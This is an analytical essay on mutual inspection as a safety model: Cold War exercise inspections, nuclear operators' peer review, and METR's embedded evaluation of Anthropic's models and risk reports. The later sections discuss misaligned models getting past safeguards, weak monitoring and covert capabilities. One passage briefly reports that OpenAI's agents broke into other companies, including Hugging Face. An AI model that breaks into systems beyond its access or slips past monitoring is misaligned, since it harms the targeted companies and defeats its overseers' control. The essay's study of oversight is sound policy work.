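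False alarms could undo this. Suppose rivals also raise five unjustified warnings a year, each costing 0.5 in delay and legal fees. The careful company now expects to lose 3 and stays out too. Rivals have a motive to raise false alarms, since each may delay a competitor's launch. Some rivals are already in dispute. Musk has been fighting OpenAI in court over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company, so OpenAI's lawyers would be suspicious of a warning from xAI.

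A larger group of testers would help, because a warning that several companies issue independently is hard to dismiss as sabotage. Two companies would also find it harder to go easy on each other. Ehsan warns that two dominant laboratories certifying each other could raise barriers to newcomers without making models much safer.

But this kind of liability penalizes a company only for releasing a model despite a warning, not for training quickly. In the earlier example, a developer that gets 5 from racing alone would still get 5, unless racing also led it to release models that its rivals had warned about.

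### The companies' responses

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, called testing between rivals "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic, so it stands to gain if each company catches the other's mistakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have taken up Musk's offer and have instead been planning a joint standards body.

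Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body on 14 July, nine days before Musk's interview appeared. Axios reports that it would test models before release, with industry funding and federal oversight. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could eventually become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordinated testing in a September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work a few days after the essay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says the body is modeled on the self-regulatory organization that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety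 Group Takes Shape* later reported that the companies had decided to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Antitrust law may still complicate any joint project, since four consumers have sued over the companies' public statements about slowing down (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Musk's favourite precedent fits this body better than it fits his own plan. At the summit he cited Hollywood, where the studios set up a film-rating system to reduce the need for government censorship. The studios leave the rating to a board instead of rating each other's films.

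If the standards body does its own testing, it could avoid several of the problems with using rivals. Its testers would have no model of their own to improve by distillation, and developers would not have to show their weaknesses to a competitor. If all the leading developers joined, they would also face the same liability. But a competitor gains from finding faults in a rival's model, which may not be true of employees of a body the developers fund. A developer would also have to trust the body as well, because the body would decide how much to tell it about its rivals.

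## Notice and inspection of military exercises in Europe

In 1987, officers from NATO, the Western military alliance, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began inspecting each other's military exercises. The inspectors came from the armies that would have fought each other in a war, not from a neutral body. Their governments had taken more than ten years to negotiate the rules.

### An exercise or an attack

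An army about to attack looks much like an army on exercise. In both cases, units leave their barracks, tanks and fuel move forward, and radio traffic increases. Warsaw Pact troops exercised in and around Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1968, a few weeks before invading it. Egypt passed off its preparations for crossing the Suez Canal in October 1973 as an annual exercise. Israel had called up reservists that spring over a false alarm, at considerable cost, and did not order a full mobilisation until the morning of the attack.

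The opposite mistake could be just as dangerous. A government that took a genuine exercise for an attack might mobilise its own army, and its neighbour might then see that mobilisation as the start of a war.

Advance notice helps because an honest army loses little by giving it and an attacker loses a lot. Suppose that one in 1,000 large gatherings of troops hides an attack. Without other information, a neighbour can hardly mobilise every time. If states announce 99% of genuine exercises weeks ahead and the attacker gives no notice, about ten exercises and the one attack are unannounced, so an unannounced gathering has about a 9% chance of hiding an attack. The neighbour can concentrate on those eleven gatherings and worry less about the other 989.

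An attacker could announce its preparations as an exercise, but it would tell its victim where and when to look. Foreign observers make this even riskier, because they may notice that the troops have brought more ammunition and field hospitals than an exercise needs.

### Notice and observers

The first rules came from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which brought together 33 European states, the United States and Canada. In its *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), they agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Giving notice was voluntary under the Act, and hosts could choose whether to invite observers, how many to invite and on what conditions.

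In a secret cable written after the Final Act and published online in 2014, the U.S. State Department called confidence-building measures "essentially an American invention" and said the Soviet Union would have preferred to keep specific military measures off the agenda. If pressed on such measures, according to the cable, Soviet diplomats might point instead to a recent Warsaw Pact proposal for a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. That pledge sounded more ambitious but did not require any state to disclose anything to the others.

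The results were poor. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a huge exercise, Zapad-81, without saying how many troops would take part. According to *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1987), the Warsaw Pact invited Western observers to nine manoeuvres in 1987, more than in the previous ten years combined.

Negotiators met in Stockholm in January 1984 to write stricter rules. President Reagan promised a search for "practical and meaningful ways to increase European security" in a speech on the eve of the conference, quoted in a policy brief by Lundin. The delegates then argued for about eighteen months over the conference's purpose. The Soviet side wanted general declarations, while NATO wanted specific obligations. The delegates reached agreement in September 1986.

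The table shows how the rules changed. The last column gives the main thresholds of the Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm rules. These thresholds have not changed since the 1992 edition.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, since 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| **Exercises covered** | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
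| **Observers** | Optional | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| **Inspection on demand** | None | Up to three a year | Up to three a year |

An online copy of the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) gives the troop threshold for inviting observers as 7,000 instead of 17,000, which must be a misprint. The peace research institute SIPRI (1988) compiled the states' exercise plans for 1988 in its yearbook. An exercise with 17,300 troops has a note that observers would come, while exercises with 14,000 and 15,000 have no such note.

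An announcement had to include the exercise's purpose, area and dates, the number of soldiers and tanks, and the number of planned aircraft flights. Every other state could send two observers to the larger exercises. The host gave them a map and daily briefings, showed them the main combat units and, where possible, let them talk to commanders and soldiers. The host could keep observers out of restricted sites and examine their binoculars.

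The Stockholm Document also set a few limits on large exercises. Each November, states exchanged a calendar of the next year's exercises. They could not hold one with more than 40,000 troops unless it was in the calendar, or one with more than 75,000 unless they had announced it a year before that calendar was due. They could still hold an exercise of any size if they planned it far enough ahead. SIPRI describes these limits as a compromise between the Warsaw Pact, which had wanted to cap the size of exercises, and NATO, which was reluctant to accept limits of any kind.

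### Inspection at 36 hours' notice

The inspection rules were the main novelty. A state that doubted whether another was complying could ask to inspect a particular area. It had to give its reasons, but a dispute over them could not delay the visit. The host had to reply within 24 hours of the request and let the team into the country within 36. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both. They could bring cameras, binoculars and dictaphones, and they sent their report to all 35 states.

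Escorts accompanied the inspectors everywhere, and the inspectors had no right to enter military vehicles, aircraft or sensitive installations. They didn't need that access to do their job, which was to find out how many troops were in the area and what they were doing.

No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, so the European part of the Soviet Union would be open to inspection for at most six days a year. Allies could use up each other's quotas with harmless inspections, so the participating states promised not to do this.

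The Soviet Union agreed to all this late in the talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* dates the breakthrough to the end of August 1986, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, told the conference that his country would accept inspections on its territory. It was unusual for a chief of staff to deliver such a message, and his doing so suggested that the army would not try to block the inspections.

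The United States made the first inspection, of Soviet forces near Minsk, at the end of August 1987. Britain inspected a Soviet and East German exercise in September, and the Soviet Union inspected one in Turkey in October.

A West German inspection the following summer shows how closely practice followed the rules. *FRG Inspectors Complete Work* (1988), from the East German state news agency ADN, reports that four West German officers arrived 36 hours after their government's request. From 12 to 14 August they inspected Soviet and East German troops in an area between Berlin and Dresden that included Teupitz, Lübbenau and Grossenhain. They used two helicopters and stayed for the full 48 hours. According to Hansard (1989), the record of the British parliament, a British team of two lieutenant colonels, a squadron leader and an army captain had spent 46 hours near Odessa that April.

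Inspections also covered exercises too small to require observers. In March 1988 the Soviet Union demanded to see a NATO exercise in northern Norway at 36 hours' notice, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported. The exercise involved 14,000 troops, so Norway had to announce it but did not have to invite observers.

By late April 1988, Eastern states had inspected four NATO exercises and Western states had inspected five Warsaw Pact ones. A British defence minister told parliament that nobody had found evidence of non-compliance (Hansard 1988). Schärli, who took part in the Stockholm negotiations, later reviewed reports of the first inspections and concluded that states had been willing to follow the rules during all 18. But he mentions rumours that some hosts or inspectors had kept to the letter of the agreement more than its spirit.

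In November 1990 the same states adopted the first Vienna Document. It added a yearly exchange of data on each country's forces, with visits to check the data. It also allowed a state worried by unusual troop movements to demand an explanation within 48 hours and to call a meeting if the answer did not satisfy it. Later editions lowered the thresholds. The most recent edition is from 2011.

### Did the measures cause restraint?

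For armies, restraint could mean smaller exercises or smaller forces, and exercises did shrink. West Germany held seven divisional exercises above the threshold of 13,000 troops in 1986 but planned only four for 1987, and it kept others to between 10,000 and 12,000. SIPRI notes that all three of Switzerland's planned exercises for 1987 also ended up below the threshold.

To the East, this could look like an attempt to avoid observers. The smaller exercises may still have been useful, since 12,000 troops provide less cover for an invasion than 20,000. But two exercises of 12,000 held side by side would provide more cover than one of 20,000, and neither would require notice.

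In November 1990, the members of both alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which required cuts in the armies themselves. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals and capped artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

The Stockholm rules may have prepared the way for later arms treaties by making inspection thinkable. Remacle (1988), in *L'inspection sur place, ou la transparence des relations internationales*, quotes an expert who in 1985 still called inspections this intrusive utopian. The Soviet Union accepted them a year later, and in December 1987 it signed a treaty with the United States on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that provided for much more extensive inspection. That treaty allowed each side up to 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, as well as permanent inspectors outside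 a missile factory. The talks that led to the 1990 treaty grew out of the same CSCE meeting in Vienna that reviewed the Stockholm measures.

The Stockholm rules made a smaller practical contribution. According to a history of the American inspection agency, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the rules needed so few people that no European country set up a full-time agency for them. Britain relied on a small group of officers, many of whom had served in its military mission in Berlin. The Americans and Soviets learned most of what they needed for 1990 from inspections under the missile treaty, which numbered more than 250 in the first year alone. Germany's new agency had 65 officers and non-commissioned officers in the autumn of 1990 and 400 two years later.

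Remacle's account also supports a different explanation, that a political thaw produced both the inspections and the cuts. For forty years, Soviet negotiators had held that inspection without disarmament was espionage. They dropped this position just as their government was starting to negotiate real reductions. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, proposed large cuts in European forces in April 1986, four months before Akhromeyev's speech. SIPRI lists on-site inspections as part of the proposal and says that one of Gorbachev's main motives was to move resources into the civilian economy.

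The order of events suggests that the thaw was the original cause. A Soviet leader who already wanted smaller armies had good reason to accept inspectors, because NATO would not have believed his offer without them. The Helsinki rules also support this view, since they were in force for ten years without a thaw and led to no cuts. But they were much weaker than the Stockholm rules, so they can't show what stricter measures would have achieved in the same years.

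The measures could still have mattered, because one side's wish for cuts is not enough if the other suspects a trick, and there was plenty of suspicion in the West. In the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence and Security Building Measures*, the record of a hearing on 1 October 1986, one speaker welcomed the inspections but added that "we will be watching closely to see if and how it is implemented". Western observers found some things to improve at an exercise in Czechoslovakia the next February and were satisfied with the exercises in East Germany that spring. This experience probably made the later treaties easier to accept, but nobody can say by how much.

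### Colin Gray's objection

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that states need arms control agreements most when they are likely to fight, but that the same hostility then prevents them from agreeing to anything that matters. Once relations are good enough for a serious agreement, he argued, they no longer need one.

SIPRI had come close to this view in 1988, when it called the Stockholm rules "essentially 'fair weather' measures" that put tolerable limits on armies with no plans for aggression. It thought the rules mattered mainly because they reflected and reinforced existing cooperation. It also noted that satellites and the new rules together had made it virtually impossible to prepare an attack in secret.

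But Gray's argument applies best to rivals who are certain of each other's intentions, good or bad. It applies less to rivals who would both prefer to cooperate but are unsure whether the other would. NATO and the Soviet Union were probably in that position in 1986, so inspections could give them important information. Most of the 35 states also had no reconnaissance satellites of their own, so the right to send four officers to inspect an exercise was more useful to Austria or Finland than to the United States.

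Gray's argument is harder to answer when relations worsen. Rules that depend on goodwill tend to become less effective just when a neighbour has most reason to be afraid, as happened in Europe after 2013.

### How the rules failed

The Stockholm Document left two gaps that the Vienna Documents never closed. The thresholds applied to troops exercising as a single activity under one command, so a state could split a large exercise into several smaller ones and describe them as unrelated. Exercises that came as a surprise to the troops taking part also needed no advance notice. The state only had to announce such an exercise when it began, and had to admit observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. This exception was reasonable, because armies need to test how fast they can react.

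Russia used both the Vienna Document's troop threshold for observers and its exemption from advance notice for surprise exercises. For Zapad-2017, a joint exercise with Belarus, it declared 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 at which it would have had to invite observers. Western governments believed that the true number, including exercises held elsewhere at the same time, was several times higher. In February 2014, President Putin ordered a surprise readiness check of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia while Russian soldiers were seizing Crimea.

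Surprise exercises do the most harm when they become routine. In the earlier example, an unannounced gathering had a 9% chance of hiding an attack because only about ten genuine exercises went unannounced. A state can hold 200 of its 999 genuine exercises without notice and break no rule. The chance then falls to about 0.5%, so an unannounced gathering gives the neighbours little more warning than they had before notice was required.

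In the spring of 2021, Russia massed around 100,000 troops near Ukraine and in Crimea and called it a readiness check. Ukraine demanded an explanation under the Vienna Document, and Russia did not attend the meeting that followed. Ukraine requested an explanation again on 11 February 2022. Russia did not respond within the 48 hours allowed for a reply, and it invaded on 24 February.

Some of the invading troops had come to Belarus for an exercise called Allied Resolve, which Belarus and Russia said was too small to require notice. NATO estimated the Russian contingent at up to 30,000. The Helsinki negotiators had worried about this kind of deception in the 1970s. Western governments recognized it through satellites and intelligence, so they learned little more when Russia ignored Ukraine's second request.

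The Vienna Document is still formally in effect, but Russia has largely stopped implementing it since its invasion of Ukraine. Efforts to revise it had already stalled, in part because Russia refused to discuss stricter rules while NATO was strengthening its forces in the east. Russia withdrew from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2023, and NATO's members then suspended their participation.

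AI developers would find it harder to make advance notice work. Satellites can pick out 300 tanks in a field, so a state that failed to announce an exercise risked exposure. A competitor may be able to see a data centre and estimate its electricity use, but not tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so an unannounced training run could go unnoticed and raise no alarm. Thresholds would also be easier to evade, because a developer could divide its training into stages and call each one a routine update. Inspectors could make up for some of this, but they would need much more access than the officers at Minsk, who could do their work without opening a tank.

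## Peer review among nuclear power operators

Although no law requires it, American nuclear power companies let each other see far more than the officers at Minsk saw. Teams that include employees of other power companies watch a plant's control room and maintenance crews for two weeks. The heads of all the other companies later hear the plant's grade.

### How the operators' bodies began

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In October, President Carter's commission of inquiry told the industry to set and police its own standards, on top of stricter federal rules. In December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes INPO at length because the commission wanted oil companies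 to set up something similar. Most of INPO's directors are chief executives of the companies it reviews, and those companies fund it.

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led operators from both sides of the Cold War to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. Like INPO, WANO organises peer reviews. It has four regional centres. INPO runs the one in Atlanta, whose members include companies from Canada, China, Romania and South Africa.

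### A review from start to finish

According to *Changing Business as Usual*, INPO reviewed each of the 66 American nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from power companies for that one review and could not inspect their own employer.

The team studied the plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks on site. It watched the staff at work, in simulator exercises and, when possible, starting up or shutting down a reactor. INPO wanted to judge how well people ran the plant, not just whether they followed the rules, so the team did not use a checklist. Writing and checking the report took another week or two.

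Only the company's chief executive and the site's managers received the results. INPO posted useful lessons, without naming the plant, on a private website for the other operators. It told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems. In its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO argues that plant staff will speak frankly only if they trust reviewers to keep what they say private.

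The grades run from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out the grade of every site. About 40% got a 1 and most of the others a 2, which left seven to ten sites with a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO praised the plants with a 1 in front of all the guests. A former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

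A poor grade also costs money, because the operators insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges less for sites with top grades. No operator had ever left INPO. One that did would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably risk losing its cover.

INPO's chief executive, Robert Willard, says in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's conference transcript *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026) that INPO now monitors plants' performance all year, including between visits, instead of every couple of years.

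### Peach Bottom

A company could still ignore a bad grade, as Philadelphia Electric did for about two years at its Peach Bottom plant. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this in a letter to one of the utility's directors on 11 January 1988, and the utility's president forwarded the letter to the regulator (Austin, 1988).

INPO found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later it called the plant's standards "unacceptably low" and gave it a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, met him privately and sent the next team earlier than usual. The regulator's chairman also met the chief executive to express concern. By November 1986, the grade had improved only to a 4.

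On 31 March 1987, the regulator ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the utility had placed on every shift to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first told the managers, without success. Witnesses told the utility's internal investigation that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights. INPO's visiting teams had criticised the supervision of these crews, but only the people who were there every day exposed how bad things were, which is a point in favour of embedded evaluators.

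*Changing Business as Usual* gives INPO more credit than Pate's letter supports. It says that INPO's concerns prompted the Peach Bottom shutdown and that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. But Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after its first grade of 5, until the engineers went to the regulator.

Even the shutdown did not change the managers' minds. They blamed the operators and sent the regulator a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel of industry experts that INPO had formed to help them. In August 1987, Pate told a board committee that the company's approach had not changed. INPO rated the plant 5 again in September. When its team presented more findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company.

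In the January letter, Pate complained that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for the failures. He enclosed copies for every director and asked the utility to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the regulator's most senior officials. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Two weeks later, another power company lent its head of nuclear operations to lead the recovery. In March, the Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) announced a new president and said that its chief executive would retire in April but stay on the board.

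INPO had been making much the same criticisms since 1984. But by early 1988 the plant had been shut down for nine months, and Pate had taken his criticisms to the directors, who could replace the managers, the insurer, which could reconsider its cover, and the regulator, which could refuse to let the plant restart. INPO had little power of its own over a company that ignored its criticisms, and nobody can say whether the letter would have worked without the shutdown.

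### Did the reviews make reactors safer?

Claims Journal (2010) reported that American reactors ran about 60% of the time after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by 2010. *Changing Business as Usual* adds that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that the rate of radiation accidents fell to about a sixth of its 1980s level. Running time is only an indirect measure of safety. Frequent unexpected shutdowns are often a sign of poor maintenance, but owners also make more money when their reactors keep running.

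The improvement in plant safety cannot all be credited to INPO, because the regulator tightened its rules after the same accident and inspected the same plants. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no reactors without peer review to use as a comparison. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. That finding depends on an estimate of how the plants would have performed without INPO.

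The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than it seems. Roughly 100 reactors have run for 45 years, or about 4,500 reactor-years. If the risk were one such accident in 5,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 40%, so a fleet with that risk could have the same clean record as a much safer one.

Cases where reviewers found something the regulator had missed are more informative. Mike King, a senior official at the regulator, said at the 2026 conference that INPO had sometimes noticed a plant getting worse before his agency did, while the plant still met every federal requirement. WANO's *Peer Review* describes a 2015 visit to the Ohi plant in Japan, where reviewers found that changes managers had made to satisfy new safety regulations had accidentally reduced safety during shutdowns.

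But WANO and the regulator chose these examples themselves, and confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to count the problems that reviewers missed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticised INPO for going too easy on some plants and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

The regulator may also be tempted to do less when peer review succeeds. Camacho reports that Ho Nieh, the regulator's chairman, has cited the industry's strong safety culture to defend a plan to reduce inspections. At Peach Bottom, however, the peers had warned the company for more than two years before the regulator closed the plant.

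### What changed after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out its emergency power, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, Tepco, belonged to WANO, but WANO's reviews concentrated on how operators ran their plants, and much of the danger at Fukushima came from where and how Tepco had built the plant.

WANO set up a commission to find its own weaknesses. The commission recommended a wider scope, changes to peer review and more consistent work by the regional centres, and WANO's board approved the proposals before a general meeting that October, according to Energy Industry Report (2012). Felgate's *Post Fukushima WANO* lists the resulting changes. Reviews would cover some aspects of a plant's design and include a grade, which INPO had used since the 1980s. WANO would review every plant at least once every four years, and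 would also review each company's head office. By 2018, WANO had reviewed every member's head office, according to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018).

Reviewers who test only finished AI models have a similar blind spot.

### Hostages of each other

Before Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators kept to themselves. The accident showed them that one company's mistake could ruin the others, and Joseph Rees described them as hostages of each other in his 1994 book, *Hostages of Each Other*. The public tends to judge nuclear power as a whole, even across borders. Fukushima led Germany to close all its reactors, although no German company had done anything wrong.

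American operators also have a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, they must all contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's own insurance. Devanney argues that this made them insurers of one another, and that they founded INPO after Three Mile Island made them recognize the danger.

The operators also had little to lose by helping each other. Most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so a company that taught another how to maintain its pumps did not lose customers to it. Some utilities have since had to compete, and INPO says they still share safety information. But they keep data about power markets to themselves, and INPO expects members not to use its information for competitive advantage. Running a reactor better also doesn't improve the electricity it produces, and these utilities had shared safety information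 for years before they had to compete.

Newcomers may not feel the same pressure. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Most of the dozens of companies now planning reactors have never built one, so they have less to lose from an accident elsewhere than a utility with ten plants. A former official at the regulator told Camacho that these companies would question anything that did not directly help them make money.

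### Which half holds for AI developers

AI developers have some stake in each other's safety, because a disaster with one company's model could lead governments to restrict them all and, in the worst case, could harm everyone. But smaller accidents may not hurt competitors. OpenAI's rivals went on selling their models after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in 2026, and a developer with a good safety record may even gain customers from a competitor's scandal. Developers also don't have to pay for each other's accidents, though a law like the Price-Anderson Act could require them to.

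Unlike nuclear utilities, AI developers compete with each other, which makes sharing safety methods less attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company knows how to cut another's yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. If that accident would cost the first company 100, sharing the method is worth 1 a year to it. A utility that loses only 0.1 by sharing will therefore share. But if an AI developer loses 5 because the method also improves its rival's product, it will share only if the rival's accident would cost it more than 500.

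Competition would also make reviewers harder for AI developers to trust. Other utilities gained little when Peach Bottom closed, so its managers could not easily dismiss criticism from them as an attempt to take its customers. An AI developer that paused on a rival's advice might lose customers to that rival.

Oil companies are a closer match for AI developers in this respect. *Changing Business as Usual* warns that they might not want inspectors to see technology they keep from competitors, and that they would need assurance that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. It also says that a trade association that has lobbied against regulation should not run the new body. The American Petroleum Institute, the association it had in mind, nevertheless set up its own safety centre.

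OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has instead cited airlines as a precedent for safety cooperation, Claims Journal reports. Airlines compete for customers and still share a great deal of safety data, since a crash can make people afraid to fly with any of them. But an airline that reports a near miss reveals little that would help a rival win passengers, and it usually flies aircraft that its rivals can buy too. The comparison is therefore a good argument for sharing incident reports but a weaker one for opening unreleased models to competitors, because those models are the product on which the developers compete.

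## METR's access to Anthropic and what a safety review reveals about capability

Nuclear operators let competitors watch their staff at work, but no AI developer does. The closest equivalent is the access Anthropic has given METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. METR has no product that competes with Anthropic's, but the evidence it has examined, and the parts of that evidence Anthropic would not let it publish, show roughly what a competitor would learn from the same access.

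### The terms of access

Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October 2026, a month after Amodei called for embedded evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

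Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners answer to a regulator and the bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into. It explains that the public cannot see everything the evaluators see because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The evaluators are supposed to examine this material and share their evidence and conclusions.

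METR's most detailed investigation so far began before the announcement. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR's list of the data it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), included training measurements, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores of internal models and forecasts for a future model.

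*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR could not question those models, but it saw the records behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic saw no such records in the 2025 exchange, when they could question each other's models.

### The October review

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers one section of the risk report Anthropic had issued in August. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without using the new access, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

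A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic had argued in a report that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe in this way was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

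The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competitor relying on the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

### Why a safety verdict describes capability

A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is able to, tries to and gets past the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer sees a 20% chance that a model would try and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail, but puts the overall risk at no more than one in 1,000. Since 20% of 50% is 10%, the reviewer must think there is at most a 1% chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe. A competitor that knows how little the reviewer trusts the alignment training and the safeguards can work this out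 from the verdict.

If the reviewer had strong evidence that the model was well aligned, and put the chance that it would try to cause a catastrophe at only 0.1%, the risk would be one in 2,000 even if the model were certainly able to cause one, so the same verdict would reveal nothing about the model's abilities. A safety review therefore reveals the most about capability when the other evidence for safety is weak, as METR found it to be in October.

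The misalignment argument in Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) also starts with capability. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Later claims are about the models' alignment and Anthropic's safeguards.

A safety review's conclusions can reveal quite specific information about capability. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and that its capabilities were roughly in line with the existing trend. The first conclusion is reassuring about safety, but the two together also give a competitor a fair idea of what it has to match.

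A safety verdict based on what a model cannot do also has to change when the model improves. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers learned from this that Anthropic's use of AI in research might be further along than Anthropic had said.

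The risk report itself had already revealed an unreleased model, which Anthropic called Model 2 and described as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE mentioned the model before the safety concerns in its headline, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic could hardly have publicly assessed Model 2's danger without revealing that it existed.

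### What each kind of evidence would tell a competitor

The last column of the table is an inference about what a competent competitor could work out from full access to each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Use in a safety review | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Test scores** | Whether a model could do serious harm | How far ahead or behind the model is |
| **Transcripts** | How a model behaves over a long task | How it solves problems, with answers to copy |
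| **Incident logs** | What went wrong and who noticed | What a model can do with its safeguards off |
| **Computing use** | Whether a developer is slowing down | The size and timing of its next model |
| **Safeguards** | Whether staff would catch a harmful act | How to build similar defences or evade them |
| **Research agendas** | Whether anyone is working on the main risks | Which methods look promising and which have failed |

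Test scores reveal the most about a developer's capabilities when they come with dates. METR recorded when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, including models Anthropic never released. Suppose a competitor's best model in September matches the score of a model Anthropic's staff had in March. The competitor is then about six months behind, even if Anthropic's released models make the gap look smaller.

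The scores of unreleased models also make it hard to argue that Anthropic's progress has not accelerated. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was no acceleration apart from one jump with Mythos. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

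Even so, the scores do not show conclusively who is ahead. When METR included other developers' models, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. A competitor would know how much it had tuned its own models, so it could narrow the range further than METR could.

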